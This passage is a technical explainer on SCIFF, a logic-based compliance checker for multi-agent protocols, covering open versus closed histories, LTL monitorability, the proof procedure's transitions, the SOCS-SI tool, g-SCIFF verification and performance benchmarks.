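The monitor may detect Bob's violation later than 20. In the procedure Alberti and colleagues describe, the monitor infers the current time from the events it receives, assuming they arrive in the order they happened. If the next message in the whole system comes from Carol at 27, the monitor can't report the violation before 27. A designer could shorten the wait by recording clock ticks as events.

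In the third version, Bob sends the number at 12 and then a refusal at 15. The refusal is within the deadline, but the message at 12 has already triggered the ban on refusals under either alternative. A set that expects the refusal contains both `E` and `EN` for the same event at 15, which condition 4 excludes. A set that expects the number satisfies condition 5 but fails condition 6, because the refusal breaks the ban. No other set is available, and no later message can remove the refusal from the history, so the violation is certain at 15 and the monitor can report it at once.

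Finally, suppose Bob sends the number at 8, two units before Alice asks, and sends nothing after that. Alice's question at 10 creates his duty to reply, but the published rule has no lower time limit, so his earlier message already fulfils that duty. The verdict is "compliant", and it becomes final when the history closes, as in the first version.

If the missing condition `T1 > T` is added, Bob's silence becomes a violation at time 20. His early message still bars him from refusing, so he can comply only by sending the number again between 11 and 19.

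The missing lower limit affects ordinary conversations too. If Bob answers at time 12 and Alice repeats her question in the same dialogue at time 30, then under the published rule his old answer counts as the reply to the new question.

Rules can also combine to settle an alternative before its deadline. Alberti and colleagues use an earlier version of query-ref, in which a reply may come up to and including ten time units after the question, and an agent that refuses must not inform when it refuses or later. Alice asks Bob what time it is at 10, so he has until 20 to reply. He refuses at 15, which forbids him from informing her from then on. Because he had not informed her before 15, that alternative fails at 15, five units before its deadline. The alternative of refusing succeeds if Bob sends no answer afterwards.

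### Open and closed histories

A history is open while further events may occur and closed once none can. The six conditions describe a closed history. If a monitor applied them literally to an open one, Bob would violate condition 5 as soon as Alice asked, because his answer would not be in the history yet.

For open histories, Alberti and colleagues use a weaker test, which requires only that the expectations not contradict the history. An expected reply passes this test as long as it can still arrive. Chesani makes the same distinction by calling a goal "achievable" in an open history and "achieved" in a closed one. When the goal is `true`, the distinction is between agents that can still comply and agents that have complied.

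In an open history, a matching event immediately and permanently fulfils an `E` or violates an `EN`. If no matching event has occurred, SCIFF can't reach a verdict until the time limit has passed. If there is no time limit, it can't declare an `E` violated or an `EN` fulfilled while more events may still come.

Backward rules give quick verdicts for the same reason. In NetBill, the deadline for the customer's request is the time of the merchant's quote. If events arrive in order and the history contains no request, the monitor can report a violation as soon as it receives the quote.

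Once the history is closed, SCIFF makes the closed world assumption that any event not in the history did not happen. Every `E` that still lacks a matching event is then violated, and every `EN` that no event has violated is fulfilled.

But someone has to decide when to close the history, and closing it too early can change the verdict. If Alice's dialogue is closed at 15 and Bob has not answered, the result is a violation, even though the rules gave him until 19. If he then answers at 17, the verdict was wrong, because it assumed that no more events would occur. The decision is easier for an old log, or for an interaction with a definite end, such as an auction.

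Conditions about missing events wait for the closing too. In the procedure that Chesani describes, `not H` takes effect only in a closed history. This changes how one should read the rule about agents that order something without paying:

`H(order(A)) ∧ not H(p(A)) → E(q(A))`

The rule works as a final check that everyone who ordered has either paid or explained the delay by the end. The expectation of an explanation appears only after the history has closed, when no new message can fulfil it, so an agent that has not paid complies only if it has already explained. The rule therefore cannot prompt a late payer to explain, although it looks as if it would.

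A designer who wants an alarm during the interaction can write both options as expectations with deadlines:

```
H(order(A), T) → E(p(A), T1) ∧ T1 < T + 10
               ∨ E(q(A), T2) ∧ T2 < T + 10
```

If an agent orders at time 5 and has neither paid nor explained by 14, the violation is certain at 15.

### Verdicts on an unfinished record

The same problem arises throughout runtime verification, the field that checks running systems against formal properties. Many of its researchers write these properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas usually describe infinite sequences of states. A monitor has only a finite beginning of such a sequence, called a prefix.

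Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that judging a prefix requires a third verdict besides "true" and "false". Their monitors return "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "false" if no continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Their example is a C++ program that should finish initializing before it starts any thread (a part of the program that runs separately). If a thread starts first, the verdict is permanently false. If initialization finishes first, the verdict is true, and the monitor can stop. Before either event, the verdict is inconclusive. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to label the program correct or incorrect before there was evidence for either.

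Bauer and colleagues also require a final verdict at the earliest event that determines it. SCIFF does not guarantee this. Its verdict can depend on several time limits at once, and Alberti and colleagues note that if the constraint solver does not deduce all the consequences of those limits, SCIFF will detect the violation only later.

A safety property is one whose violations always show up in some finite prefix of the conversation. For example, a single refusal proves that "Bob never refuses" has been violated. With a co-safety property, such as "Bob answers at some time", every satisfaction shows up in some finite prefix. A liveness property is one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy, so no prefix can prove a violation. "Bob answers at some time" is also a liveness property, because he can always answer later.

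The table applies these ideas to rules about Alice and Bob, assuming that the history is still open and that time keeps advancing.

| Rule | Can the monitor confirm that it was kept? | Can the monitor confirm that it was broken? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob never refuses | No | Yes | Safety |
| Bob answers at some time | Yes | No | Co-safety |
| Bob answers before time 20 | Yes | Yes | Both |
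| Every question eventually gets an answer | No | No | Neither |
| Every question gets an answer in less than ten units | No | Yes | Safety |

### "Every request is eventually answered"

The fourth rule in the table is among the most natural things to ask of a protocol. In LTL it is `G(r → F a)`, where G means "always", F means "eventually", r is a request and a is an answer. In SCIFF it would be a rule with an unlimited expectation in its head:

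`H(request, T) → E(answer, T1) ∧ T1 > T`

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, point out that no finite record can prove or disprove the rule that every question is eventually answered. If Alice has waited a thousand time units for an answer, Bob may still send one, so the record doesn't prove a violation. If Bob has answered every question so far, Alice may ask another that he never answers, so the record doesn't prove that the rule will hold either. Every record fits one of these two cases, so the verdict always stays inconclusive.

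This difficulty comes from combining "every" with "eventually". The monitor can never confirm the rule, because new questions can always arrive, and it can never refute it, because answers can always come later. If the rule covered only a single question, Bob's answer would settle the matter.

Bauer and colleagues take their account of such cases from Pnueli and Zaks. A property is non-monitorable after a given prefix if no continuation can lead to a final verdict. They call such a prefix "ugly", while "good" prefixes prove a property true and "bad" ones prove it false. For the rule about requests, even the empty prefix is ugly, so the monitor could stop before the first message.

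These properties are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a collection of specifications used in real projects. For 43 of them (44 according to a later passage), the monitor had a single state and could return only "inconclusive".

A property is monitorable in this sense if a final verdict always remains possible, even if one never arrives. For example, the requirement that no failure ever occurs and that success eventually does is monitorable, because a failure at any point would prove a violation. But a system that runs forever without failing or succeeding also violates the requirement, and no finite record could prove that. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* notes that several other researchers define the term more strictly, so that only certain safety properties qualify and this requirement does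 not. The stricter definitions are more useful to someone who relies on the monitor to catch every violation.

Bauer and colleagues divide the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending roughly on whether the rule would hold if the record ended now. The rule is presumably false while Alice's question is unanswered, and becomes presumably true again when Bob answers. These verdicts help an operator see which conversations need attention, but they can change with every message.

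Closing the history produces a definite verdict, because no more questions or answers can be added. Any question still unanswered is a violation. This corresponds to a version of LTL for finite sequences that Manna and Pnueli proposed, in which "eventually" means "before the end of the sequence". Closing the history also changes the rule, since whether Bob complied now depends on when the history closed.

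### What a deadline costs

Adding `T1 < T + 10` to the head of the rule lets the monitor detect violations while the agents are still interacting. Each question now has a deadline, and once it passes without an answer, no continuation can satisfy the rule. Plain LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them. Bauer and colleagues therefore extend their three verdicts to TLTL, a timed version of the logic, although building a monitor for it is more complicated.

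With the deadline, the monitor can prove a violation, but it still can't prove compliance while Alice may ask further questions. It can prove compliance only if the history closes or the rule concerns a fixed number of questions.

The new rule is also stricter than the old one. If Bob answers at 21, he satisfies the old rule, which only requires an eventual answer, but violates the new one by missing the deadline. Alberti and colleagues list failure to keep up with tight deadlines as a cause of violations, along with malice and bad design, and the monitor cannot tell from a missed deadline which of the three caused it. A longer limit means fewer violations by slow agents, but it delays the detection of dishonest ones. With a limit of 1,000 units, Bob could ignore Alice's question until 1010 before anyone could prove a violation.

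Finally, the deadline makes the verdict depend on the recorded times. Under the rule without a deadline, it made no difference whether Bob's answer carried the time 19 or 20. Under the new rule, that difference determines whether he complied. An inaccurate clock, or a message that reaches the monitor late, can therefore put an honest agent in violation.

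## How does the checker reason as messages arrive?

SCIFF's proof procedure searches for a set of expectations that meets the conditions for compliance. It starts before the first message, with only the protocol and the goal, and each new event narrows or extends the possibilities.

### The state of a check

At any time, SCIFF holds one or more nodes, each describing one possible course of the interaction. Alberti defines a node as a list of seven parts. The table shows these parts just after SCIFF processes Alice's question at time 10, in the node where Bob is expected to tell her the number.

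| Part | What it holds | Contents at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolvent | Goals still to deal with | Nothing |
| Constraint store | Limits on the values of variables | `T1 < 20` |
| Partially solved integrity constraints | The protocol's rules, and copies whose conditions are partly met | The two query-ref rules |
| Pending expectations | Expectations that no event has settled | Bob's answer at `T1` |
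| History | Recorded events, marked open or closed | Alice's question, open |
| Fulfilled expectations | Expectations that events have confirmed | None |
| Violated expectations | Expectations that events or deadlines have contradicted | None |

Chesani adds an eighth part for hypotheses that are not expectations, such as a diagnosis of flu.

The umbrella rule has two conditions, a promise and rain. When Alice makes her promise at time 10, SCIFF stores a partly matched copy of the rule, with her promise filled in and rain as the only remaining condition. The original rule also stays in the node, so it can apply to the next promise.

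SCIFF starts from a single node containing the goal, the rules and any events already recorded. Each step, called a transition, replaces a node with one or more new nodes, forming a tree. Everything in a node must be true at the same time, and each branch is an alternative way the interaction could be compliant. A branch fails if its constraints have no solution or it contains a violated expectation. The history violates the protocol only if every branch fails.

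### From Alice's question to an expectation

The happening transition takes Alice's message from a queue and adds it to the history. In the version Alberti and colleagues describe, the transition applies to every branch that has not failed, because the same events have occurred in all of them, even though their expectations differ.

Propagation then compares the message with the conditions of the rules. The message has the form that the first query-ref rule requires, so SCIFF copies the rule and replaces that condition with an equation (the times, 10 and `T`, go into a similar one):

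`tell(alice, bob, query_ref(phone_number), d1) = tell(Asker, Replier, query_ref(Info), D)`

Case analysis considers both possibilities for the equation. If the two sides are equal, SCIFF continues with the rest of the copied rule. If they differ, the copy requires nothing. Here the second possibility fails immediately because the message matches the pattern.

This step is usually trivial for recorded events because they contain no unknown values, but hypotheses can contain them. In *The CHR-based Implementation of the SCIFF Abductive System*, Alberti, Gavanelli and Lamma give an example in which SCIFF has assumed `a(X)` for an unknown X and reduced a rule to `X > 1 → r(1)`. In one branch, X is greater than 1 and `r(1)` becomes a goal, while in the other, X is at most 1 and the rule has no effect.

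The copied query-ref rule has one more condition, `qr_deadline(Limit)`, which no event can match. Unfolding replaces it with its definition in the knowledge base, so `Limit` becomes 10. All the conditions now hold, and the head of the rule becomes a goal.

That head has two alternatives, so splitting creates a branch for each. Before time 20, Bob should inform Alice in branch A or refuse in branch B. Abduction then moves the expectation in each branch from the goals to the pending expectations, and the time limit goes into the constraint store. The procedure can now wait for another message.

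### Bob's answer and the surviving branch

Bob sends the number at time 12, and SCIFF adds his message to the history in both branches. In branch A, the message could be the expected answer, so the transition for fulfilling an `E` creates two further branches. In A1, SCIFF assumes this is the expected answer. It binds `Answer` to 5551234 and `T1` to 12, which is within the limit, and moves the expectation to the fulfilled set. In A2, SCIFF assumes the expected answer is some other message, so the expectation stays pending.

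Bob's message also matches the condition of the second query-ref rule. Every branch therefore acquires a ban on his refusing, at any time. In branch B this collides with the expected refusal. SCIFF checks for such collisions as if each protocol contained an extra rule:

`E(Event, T) ∧ EN(Event, T) → false`

Branch B expects a refusal, but refusing is forbidden at every possible time, so the branch fails at 12, long before its own deadline.

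```
Alice asks at 10
├── A: Bob should inform her before 20
│   ├── A1: his message at 12 is the expected answer    survives
│   └── A2: the expected answer is another message      fails after the deadline
└── B: Bob should refuse before 20                      fails at 12
```

Some protocols need a branch like A2, though it seems to serve no purpose here. Suppose a rule expects Bob to answer and Alice to confirm within two time units of his answer. Bob answers at 12 and again at 16, and Alice confirms at 17. A checker that matched the expectation only with the answer at 12 would report a missing confirmation. The branch that leaves this answer unmatched can use the one at 16, so the history complies. Alberti lets users switch off the extra branch for chosen expectations, which is safe if only one event can fulfil each of them.

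If Bob sends a refusal at 15, the transition for violating an `EN` applies in both A1 and A2. SCIFF again checks whether the forbidden event and the recorded one are the same. They cannot differ because the ban covers every time, so both branches fail and the violation is certain.

If a ban contains an unknown value, the checker can rule out one value and continue. In Chesani's example, some agent A should perform a task and nobody should interrupt A. If somebody interrupts Dave, the branch in which A is Dave fails. Another branch remains with the constraint that A is not Dave, so a different agent can still perform the task.

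Suppose instead that Bob sends nothing more, and the next event is an unrelated message from Carol at 27. In branch A2, the expected answer had to come before 20, but no recorded message matches it and the current time must be at least 27. SCIFF therefore moves the expectation to the violated set, and A2 fails. Alberti and colleagues suggest trying this transition only when no other applies, because SCIFF has then already compared the expectation with every event. The passing of a deadline can also fulfil a ban, if the forbidden event has not occurred by then.

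Closure applies only when no other transition does. It creates one branch that assumes no more events will occur and another that leaves the history open. In the closed branch, SCIFF settles whatever is still pending. For A1, that is only the ban on refusing, which is now fulfilled. The branch succeeds because it has no goals left, its constraints have a solution, and it contains no violated expectation. SCIFF then reads the answer from the node: Bob's expected message at 12 and the ban on his refusing. If another event arrives, the closed branch fails and the procedure continues from the open one.

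Non-happening applies after closure and handles conditions of the form `not H`, which query-ref lacks. For example, a rule might require an explanation from anyone who has ordered but not paid. If two customers have ordered and one has paid, SCIFF assumes once the history is closed that no payment occurred except the recorded one, so the rule applies to the other customer.

### What SCIFF added to IFF

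Many of these steps come from IFF, an abductive proof procedure that Fung and Kowalski published in 1997. Its name stands for "if and only if". As Mancarella, Terreni and colleagues (2009), in *The CIFF Proof Procedure for Abductive Logic Programming with Constraints*, explain, IFF first gathers all the clauses for a predicate into one definition. The doctor's two clauses about sneezing become:

`sneeze ↔ flu ∨ hay_fever`

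A patient sneezes if and only if one of the two causes is present. A predicate with no clauses becomes equivalent to `false`, unless the program may assume it. IFF then joins the query to the integrity constraints and rewrites the result by unfolding, propagation, case analysis and splitting. When two hypotheses might be the same, a step called factoring creates one branch that merges them and another that keeps them apart.

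In IFF, no events arrive during the proof. SCIFF added the happening, closure and non-happening transitions to handle events that do, and the fulfilment and violation transitions to compare hypotheses with what occurs. The "S" in its name refers to agent societies and the "C" to the numerical constraints it can place on variables.

Another addition concerns variables, because IFF accepts an integrity constraint only if every variable in it also occurs in the body. Neither query-ref rule meets this condition, since `Answer` and `T1` occur only in the head of the rule about replying, and `Tr` occurs only in the head of the ban on refusals. IFF would therefore reject the protocol even if it had the complete history in advance.

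The variable `Tr` is also a problem for IFF, because it means "all times" and IFF's hypotheses contain only "some" variables. SCIFF records which meaning each variable has. When it compares a ban with an event or a rule, it uses a copy of the ban with fresh "all" variables, so applying the ban to one time leaves it in force for the others. It does not rename a "some" variable in a hypothesis, because that variable stands for the same unknown value wherever it occurs.

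Mancarella and colleagues present CIFF, which also extends IFF with numerical constraints. It relaxes the restrictions on variables by checking for problems during the proof instead of excluding rules beforehand. However, it was mainly used inside an agent, for planning and reacting. According to Alberti and colleagues, the 2004 version did not confirm hypotheses against events or allow "all" variables in hypotheses, and a monitor of other agents' messages needs both features.

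### What the theorems guarantee

Chesani states the soundness and completeness theorems separately for open and closed histories. In the table, Δ is a set of expectations, as before.

| Result | What it states | What it means for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Closed soundness | If a branch succeeds with Δ on a closed history, Δ achieves the goal | A final "compliant" is correct |
| Closed completeness | If some Δ achieves the goal on a closed history, a branch succeeds | If no branch succeeds, the violation is real |
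| Open soundness | If a branch succeeds with Δ on an open history, the goal is achievable with Δ | The expectations do not contradict the record so far |
| Open completeness | If the goal is achievable on an open history, a branch succeeds | If no branch succeeds, the agents can no longer comply |
| Termination | Under the conditions below, every derivation is finite | The checker eventually finishes its work on the record |

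SCIFF therefore doesn't accept an interaction that breaks the rules (soundness) or reject one that follows them (completeness). The completeness theorems apply to goals without variables, such as the usual goal `true`. They also guarantee that every expectation SCIFF finds belongs to the given Δ once its variables have values. SCIFF may find fewer expectations than Δ contains, since Δ can include some that the rules never required.

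Alberti's thesis reports proofs of soundness and termination, but not yet of completeness. Chesani's 2007 thesis states the completeness theorems, and the 2008 journal article by Alberti and colleagues also includes completeness.

Termination depends on the protocol. Its knowledge base, rules and goal must be acyclic, which means that one can assign a whole number to each statement so that the number falls whenever a clause or rule leads from one statement to another. Whole numbers cannot fall forever without going below zero, so every such chain ends. This rule breaks the condition:

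`E(report(X), T) → E(report(X), T1) ∧ T1 > T`

Each expected report calls for a later one, and SCIFF would generate expectations without end.

The rules and goal must also be bounded, which roughly means that the starting numbers have a maximum. Lists of unknown length can cause trouble. Alberti and colleagues consider a rule that requires something for every member of a list, where membership is defined recursively. If SCIFF unfolds the definition before the list is available, it generates one copy of the rule for a first member, another for a second, and so on forever. If it waits for the list `[1, 2, 3]`, it generates only three copies. Later versions therefore delay unfolding for most definitions, but immediately unfold predicates that consist only of facts, such as `qr_deadline`. This also avoids looking up the limit again for every question.

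If the history grows during the proof, the theorem further requires the final history to be finite. It also requires SCIFF to admit a new event only when no other transition applies, and to apply non-happening as soon as it can after closure. The condition on new events keeps a stream of messages from interrupting the reasoning indefinitely, but the messages have to wait in the queue. The theorem doesn't limit how long the processing takes, and if messages arrive faster than SCIFF can process them, its verdict concerns an increasingly old part of the conversation.

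The constraint solver can weaken these guarantees in practice. The proof of termination assumes that the solver always stops. Some solvers also return "unknown" for constraints they cannot decide. SCIFF may then keep a branch whose constraints no values satisfy, and this shows up only when it tries to extract an answer. The theorems also do not protect against a badly written rule. For example, SCIFF accepts Bob's answer at time 8, before Alice had asked, and is still sound because the published protocol allows it.

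### Turning the transitions into a program

The transitions specify which branches exist but not the order in which to explore them. The program is written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and uses its depth-first search. It follows one branch until that branch fails, then returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative. One branch that does not fail is enough to show compliance, so the program must search the whole tree before it can report a violation.

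This order affects what an operator sees. If Bob refuses at 12, he has complied, but a search that started with branch A would still be waiting for the number and would turn to branch B only when branch A failed. The final verdict would be the same. Alberti regrets that depth-first search gives up a complete view of the live branches, but considers the simpler program and the savings in time and memory more important. On a protocol that breaks the termination conditions, the search could also follow an infinite branch and never reach a successful one.

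SCIFF's developers wrote most of its transitions in Constraint Handling Rules (CHR), a language whose rules rewrite a store of facts and constraints. A CHR rule can replace items in the store, add new ones, or keep some and replace others. For example, a rule for ≤ can replace `A ≤ B` and `B ≤ A` with `A = B`. SCIFF's store holds its events, expectations and partly matched rules. A single rule checks for collisions between `E` and `EN`. Whenever the store contains an expectation and a ban, the rule adds the requirement that they not match. If event `a` is expected at an unknown time T and forbidden at time 3, the solver derives that T is not 3.

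Earlier abductive systems in CHR turned each integrity constraint directly into a CHR rule. This has less overhead, but the body of such a rule can contain only items from the store, so it can't include a condition like `qr_deadline(Limit)`, which the program has to look up in the knowledge base. The approach also prevents a sound treatment of `not`. SCIFF instead stores the integrity constraints as data, so the transitions can work on them.

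The 2011 version also finishes the transitions that don't create branches before starting those that do. If a non-branching transition fails, the program avoids opening branches that could not succeed.

### SOCS-SI

SCIFF needs a supply of events, and its raw output is hard to read. SOCS-SI provides the connections and the display. Alberti, Chesani and colleagues (2005), in *SOCS-SI*, describe three main modules, all in Java:

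- The Event Recorder collects events from their sources.
- The History Manager assembles them into a history.
- The Social Compliance Verifier passes the events to SCIFF, which checks them against the protocol.

A message from Bob goes through the modules in that order. According to Chesani, SCIFF fetches the message from the History Manager only when it is ready for a new event, which fits the condition in the termination theorem. The verifier then displays the resulting expectations. The user supplies the integrity constraints and the knowledge base as text files.

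Events can come from a log file, a user typing them in, or a network. The developers connected SOCS-SI to two agent platforms, JADE and the SOCS project's PROSOCS, as well as to the coordination platform TuCSoN and an email system. To add another source, a programmer writes a Java class with three operations, which wait for the next message, send a message to the agents, and return the current time.

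When an agent stays silent, SCIFF needs the time operation to detect a missed deadline before the next event. Chesani explains that SOCS-SI uses this operation to check deadlines. In *A demonstration of SOCS-SI*, Alberti, Chesani and colleagues show the tool detecting, as the deadline expires, that an agent has failed to act. Their demonstration uses a sealed-bid auction, where the auctioneer may fail to notify the losers or may tell a bidder that it has both won and lost.

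The main window lists the messages at the bottom and the agents on the left. An agent appears in the list once it has sent a message, so nobody has to register it beforehand. The largest area shows the expectations, coloured by whether they are pending, fulfilled or violated. The user can restrict this area to a single agent, and can also process the messages one at a time, as in a debugger.

A separate view displays the proof tree, including the failed branches. Prolog normally returns the values it found when a query succeeds, but gives no reason when one fails. SCIFF keeps violated expectations in the node partly to avoid this, and SOCS-SI underlines the cause of failure in each failed node. If Bob never replies, for example, one branch fails because he didn't send the number and another because he didn't send a refusal. Either message would have been enough, so neither omission is the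 sole cause.

The proof procedure is also available without SOCS-SI. The University of Bologna's *SCIFF Overview* offers versions for SICStus Prolog and SWI-Prolog. These versions have no graphical interface, but the university provides a separate editor for writing protocols.

### Generating histories before any run

A variant called g-SCIFF uses the same rules for Type 3 verification, which proves properties of a protocol before any agent runs. It also treats events as hypotheses. Where SCIFF would wait for an expected message, g-SCIFF adds one to the history, as if the protocol contained the rule `E(X, T) → H(X, T)`. The generated events may contain variables, so one history can stand for many. To test whether every compliant history has some property, a designer gives g-SCIFF the negation of the property as its goal. If the search succeeds, the history it returns is a counterexample.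 Chesani reports that g-SCIFF found a known attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, in which two agents prove their identities by exchanging encrypted secret numbers. In the six-message history it generated, an intruder impersonates one agent to another. The designers had named the three agents in the goal and fixed the times of two messages to speed up the search.

Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one. Chesani proves that g-SCIFF is sound, so its counterexamples are genuine, but neither thesis proves it complete, so it might miss one. Termination is also harder to guarantee for g-SCIFF than for SCIFF. If every ping requires a later pong and every pong a later ping, SCIFF waits for the next message, whereas g-SCIFF would keep generating messages forever. To address this, Alberti searches short histories first and then longer ones, but this can rule out counterexamples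 only up to a given length.

The NetBill result shows another risk, that the rules checked may differ from the rules published. Both theses report that g-SCIFF found no history in which the merchant is paid without the customer receiving the goods, or the reverse. However, the eight rules they print allow a history in which the merchant endorses a payment order, the server returns a signed result, and the merchant sends a receipt, but nobody delivers the goods. When the designers removed the rule requiring a receipt, g-SCIFF generated a history with a payment before the endorsement, which no printed rule requires. The program they ran therefore probably contained a further rule, and the reported result applies to that version of the protocol.

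## How fast is the checker, and where has it been used?

The termination theorem guarantees that SCIFF will finish checking a suitable protocol, but not that it will finish quickly. Chesani and Alberti measured how long checking takes on a PC with a 2 GHz Pentium IV processor and 512 MB of memory, running Windows XP and SICStus Prolog 3.10.1, and the 2007 thesis reports the results. A current computer would be much faster, and two of the three tests used artificial protocols, so how the times grow matters more than their exact values.

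### Longer histories and more alternatives

The first test had a single rule, which required an answer to every question. The history consisted of question-and-answer pairs, each in its own dialogue. The rule had no alternatives, so only the length of the history varied.

| Messages | SCIFF alone (seconds) | With SOCS-SI (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 6.13 |
| 400 | 3.00 | 82.47 |
| 1,000 | 12.16 | Did not complete |
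| 2,000 | 41.21 | Did not complete |
| 4,000 | 165.89 | Did not complete |
| 5,000 | 259.02 | Did not complete |

Doubling the history from 2,000 to 4,000 messages quadrupled the checking time, so each message takes longer to check than the ones before it. The first 1,000 messages took about 12 milliseconds each, while messages 4,001 to 5,000 averaged 93 milliseconds. At that rate, a live monitor on this machine would fall behind if more than about eleven messages arrived per second.

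The graphical tool was 27 times slower than SCIFF alone at 400 messages, and it ran out of memory on much shorter histories than SCIFF did. It is better suited to a designer testing a protocol than to an operator with a large log.

The rule in this test never connects one dialogue with another, so an operator could avoid much of the growth in checking time by splitting the dialogues into separate histories. SCIFF would check fifty histories of 100 messages, at 0.76 seconds per history, in 38 seconds instead of 259. This wouldn't work for a rule that spans dialogues, such as a limit on how many orders a customer may have open at once.

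The second test kept the history at two messages and increased the number of alternatives in the rule's head. (The thesis labels this column "No. of Messages", but it counts alternatives.) The reply matched only the last alternative. SCIFF tries alternatives in the order the designer wrote them, so it had to reject all the others first. SCIFF took 0.9 seconds with 100 alternatives, 20 seconds with 500 and 112 seconds with 1,000.

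The rule in this test had 100 alternatives but applied only once. Few designers would write such a rule, and query-ref has only two alternatives. But when a rule with two alternatives applies to many agents, the number of possible combinations can double with each agent.

### The auction test

The third test used a more realistic protocol, an auction in which suppliers bid to sell goods to the auctioneer. The auctioneer opens the auction, each bidder bids, and the auctioneer closes the auction and tells each bidder whether it has won or lost. With 50 bidders, this takes 200 messages. To create a violation, the testers left out the last notification to one bidder.

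They wrote the rule about notifications in two ways. Shortened, the two heads are:

```
E(answer(win, Bidder), T) ∨ E(answer(lose, Bidder), T)

E(answer(Result, Bidder), T) ∧ Result :: [win, lose]
```

Both accept the same behaviour, but the first creates two branches for every bid while the second creates one. In that single branch, `Result` is a domain variable, so its value must come from the list `[win, lose]`. The constraint solver keeps both values available until the auctioneer's message determines which one applies.

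The testers ran the first version with SCIFF's normal search and the second with a pruned search that leaves out the extra branch for each possible fulfilment.

| Bidders | Compliant, "or" (seconds) | Compliant, domain variable (seconds) | Violation, "or" (seconds) | Violation, domain variable (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not reported | Not reported | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | Not reported | Not reported | 55 | 0 |
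| 5 | 1 | 1 | No answer after several minutes | 0 |
| 50 | 21 | 30 | Not attempted | 26 |

The "or" version was slightly faster on compliant auctions because the search happened to go straight to a branch that succeeded. SCIFF has to search the whole tree before it can report a violation, and the branches multiply with each bidder. Suppose the auctioneer never notifies Carol. When a branch fails, SCIFF returns to its most recent choice, which may be whether Bob should have won or lost. That choice has nothing to do with Carol, but SCIFF tries the other alternative and fails again. With 50 bidders, the win-or-lose choices alone allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

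A monitor that confirms good behaviour in a second but can't report a violation after several minutes is of little use, so the second setup is a large improvement. But the testers changed both the rule and the search, and their results don't show how much each change contributed. Going from three bidders to four multiplied the time by about eight. One more choice between two alternatives would only double the combinations, which suggests that the extra fulfilment branches caused much of the increase.

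Neither change works for every protocol. Pruning is safe only for some expectations, and a domain variable works only when the alternatives are the same message with different values. Query-ref uses two different messages, `inform` and `refuse`, so its designer would first have to combine them into one type of reply.

### Why some protocols will always be slow

Better rules and better programs can't make SCIFF fast on every protocol. Its knowledge base is a logic program, and Alberti and colleagues point out that Prolog is a special case of abductive logic programming in which the program makes no assumptions. Prolog is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform, so the full SCIFF language is too. No general method can therefore decide, for every protocol, whether the check will finish. Frühwirth (2017), in *Constraint Handling Rules*, notes the same consequence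 for CHR, the language in which most of SCIFF's transitions are written.

Abduction remains hard even in propositional logic, which has no variables, numbers or recursion. *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions* cites a 1995 proof by Eiter and Gottlob that deciding whether an observation has an explanation is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty.

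The first level includes problems such as timetabling, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. At the second level, checking can be hard too. Checking an explanation means showing that the observation follows in every situation that fits the explanation and the background knowledge, and each additional statement can double the number of situations. "Complete" means that a problem is as hard as any at its level. No known algorithm solves such problems in time polynomial in their size.

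This result describes the worst case for arbitrary formulas, and most protocols are much simpler. For example, Query-ref's knowledge base is a single fact, and recorded events contain no unknown values. A designer who stays within the conditions that guarantee termination can keep the search small by using few alternatives, replacing "or" with domain variables where possible, and giving expectations deadlines so that branches that cannot succeed fail early.

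### Later measurements

Alberti and colleagues compared the 2005 and 2011 versions of SCIFF on a 1.5 GHz laptop processor. The time for an auction protocol fell from 2.27 seconds to 0.37, and the time for a planning problem fell from 45.0 seconds to 15.7. Two checks of web services against a protocol improved less, from 84.4 seconds to 36.8 and from 3.7 to 3.3. The developers credit better indexing of stored items and earlier lookup of simple facts, among other changes. They do not give the number of bidders, so the auction figures can't be compared with those from 2007.

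In *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016), Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues tested a harder task, in which the log may lack some events and SCIFF may assume they happened. They used a model of student admissions at Frankfurt University with 29 activities, to which they added a loop and a parallel branch. They ran the tests on a computer with a 2.4 GHz Core i7 processor and 8 GB of memory. Because the loop could produce ever longer histories, they limited the length of a completed history.

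In one test, the log held 15 events, a completed history could have up to 32, and the testers didn't specify which activities are always or never logged. SCIFF took 11 minutes to find one way of completing the log and 3.8 hours to find all 36. When the testers supplied this logging information for about half the activities, SCIFF took about a second on a log of the same length, because only one completion was possible.

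More recorded events often made this task slower. For each activity that the model expects, SCIFF has to consider both that a recorded event matches it and that the activity went unrecorded. Events without names slow it further, since each could be any activity. With two names missing from a history of 16 events, the computation took a couple of hours. An operator who needs only a yes or no can stop at the first completion, but a "no" requires the full search.

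The largest reported speed-up comes from a different program, PIFFC, which translates abductive programs into ordinary Prolog without using CHR (Gavanelli, Julián-Iranzo and Sáenz-Pérez, 2024, *An efficient propositional system for Abductive Logic Programming*). PIFFC gave the same answers as SCIFF on more than 90 test programs and ran up to 2,002 times faster on nine benchmarks.

That figure comes from a benchmark with a long chain of assumptions and no alternatives. On the two benchmarks with many alternatives, PIFFC ran only 2.6 and 1.7 times faster than SCIFF, and it was slower once compiling and loading time was included. Auction violations took so long to detect because of the alternatives, so the largest speed-up is little evidence of how much PIFFC would speed up those checks.

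PIFFC also can't yet check a protocol like query-ref, because it handles only propositional programs. A rule about all agents and all times would need a separate copy for every combination of agents and times. Gavanelli and colleagues plan to add variables and constraint solvers, and describe PIFFC as a first step towards a faster SCIFF.

SCIFF is still usable. Gavanelli and colleagues cite a 2022 release, and they ran their comparison on a development version of SWI-Prolog from October 2023. The University of Bologna plans to drop the SICStus Prolog 3 version. The newer version, for SICStus 4 and SWI-Prolog, is usually faster, though not for every application. The university's undated download page lists tests on Windows XP and Vista, which suggests that nobody has revised the page for many years.

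### Mobile phones and the TCP handshake

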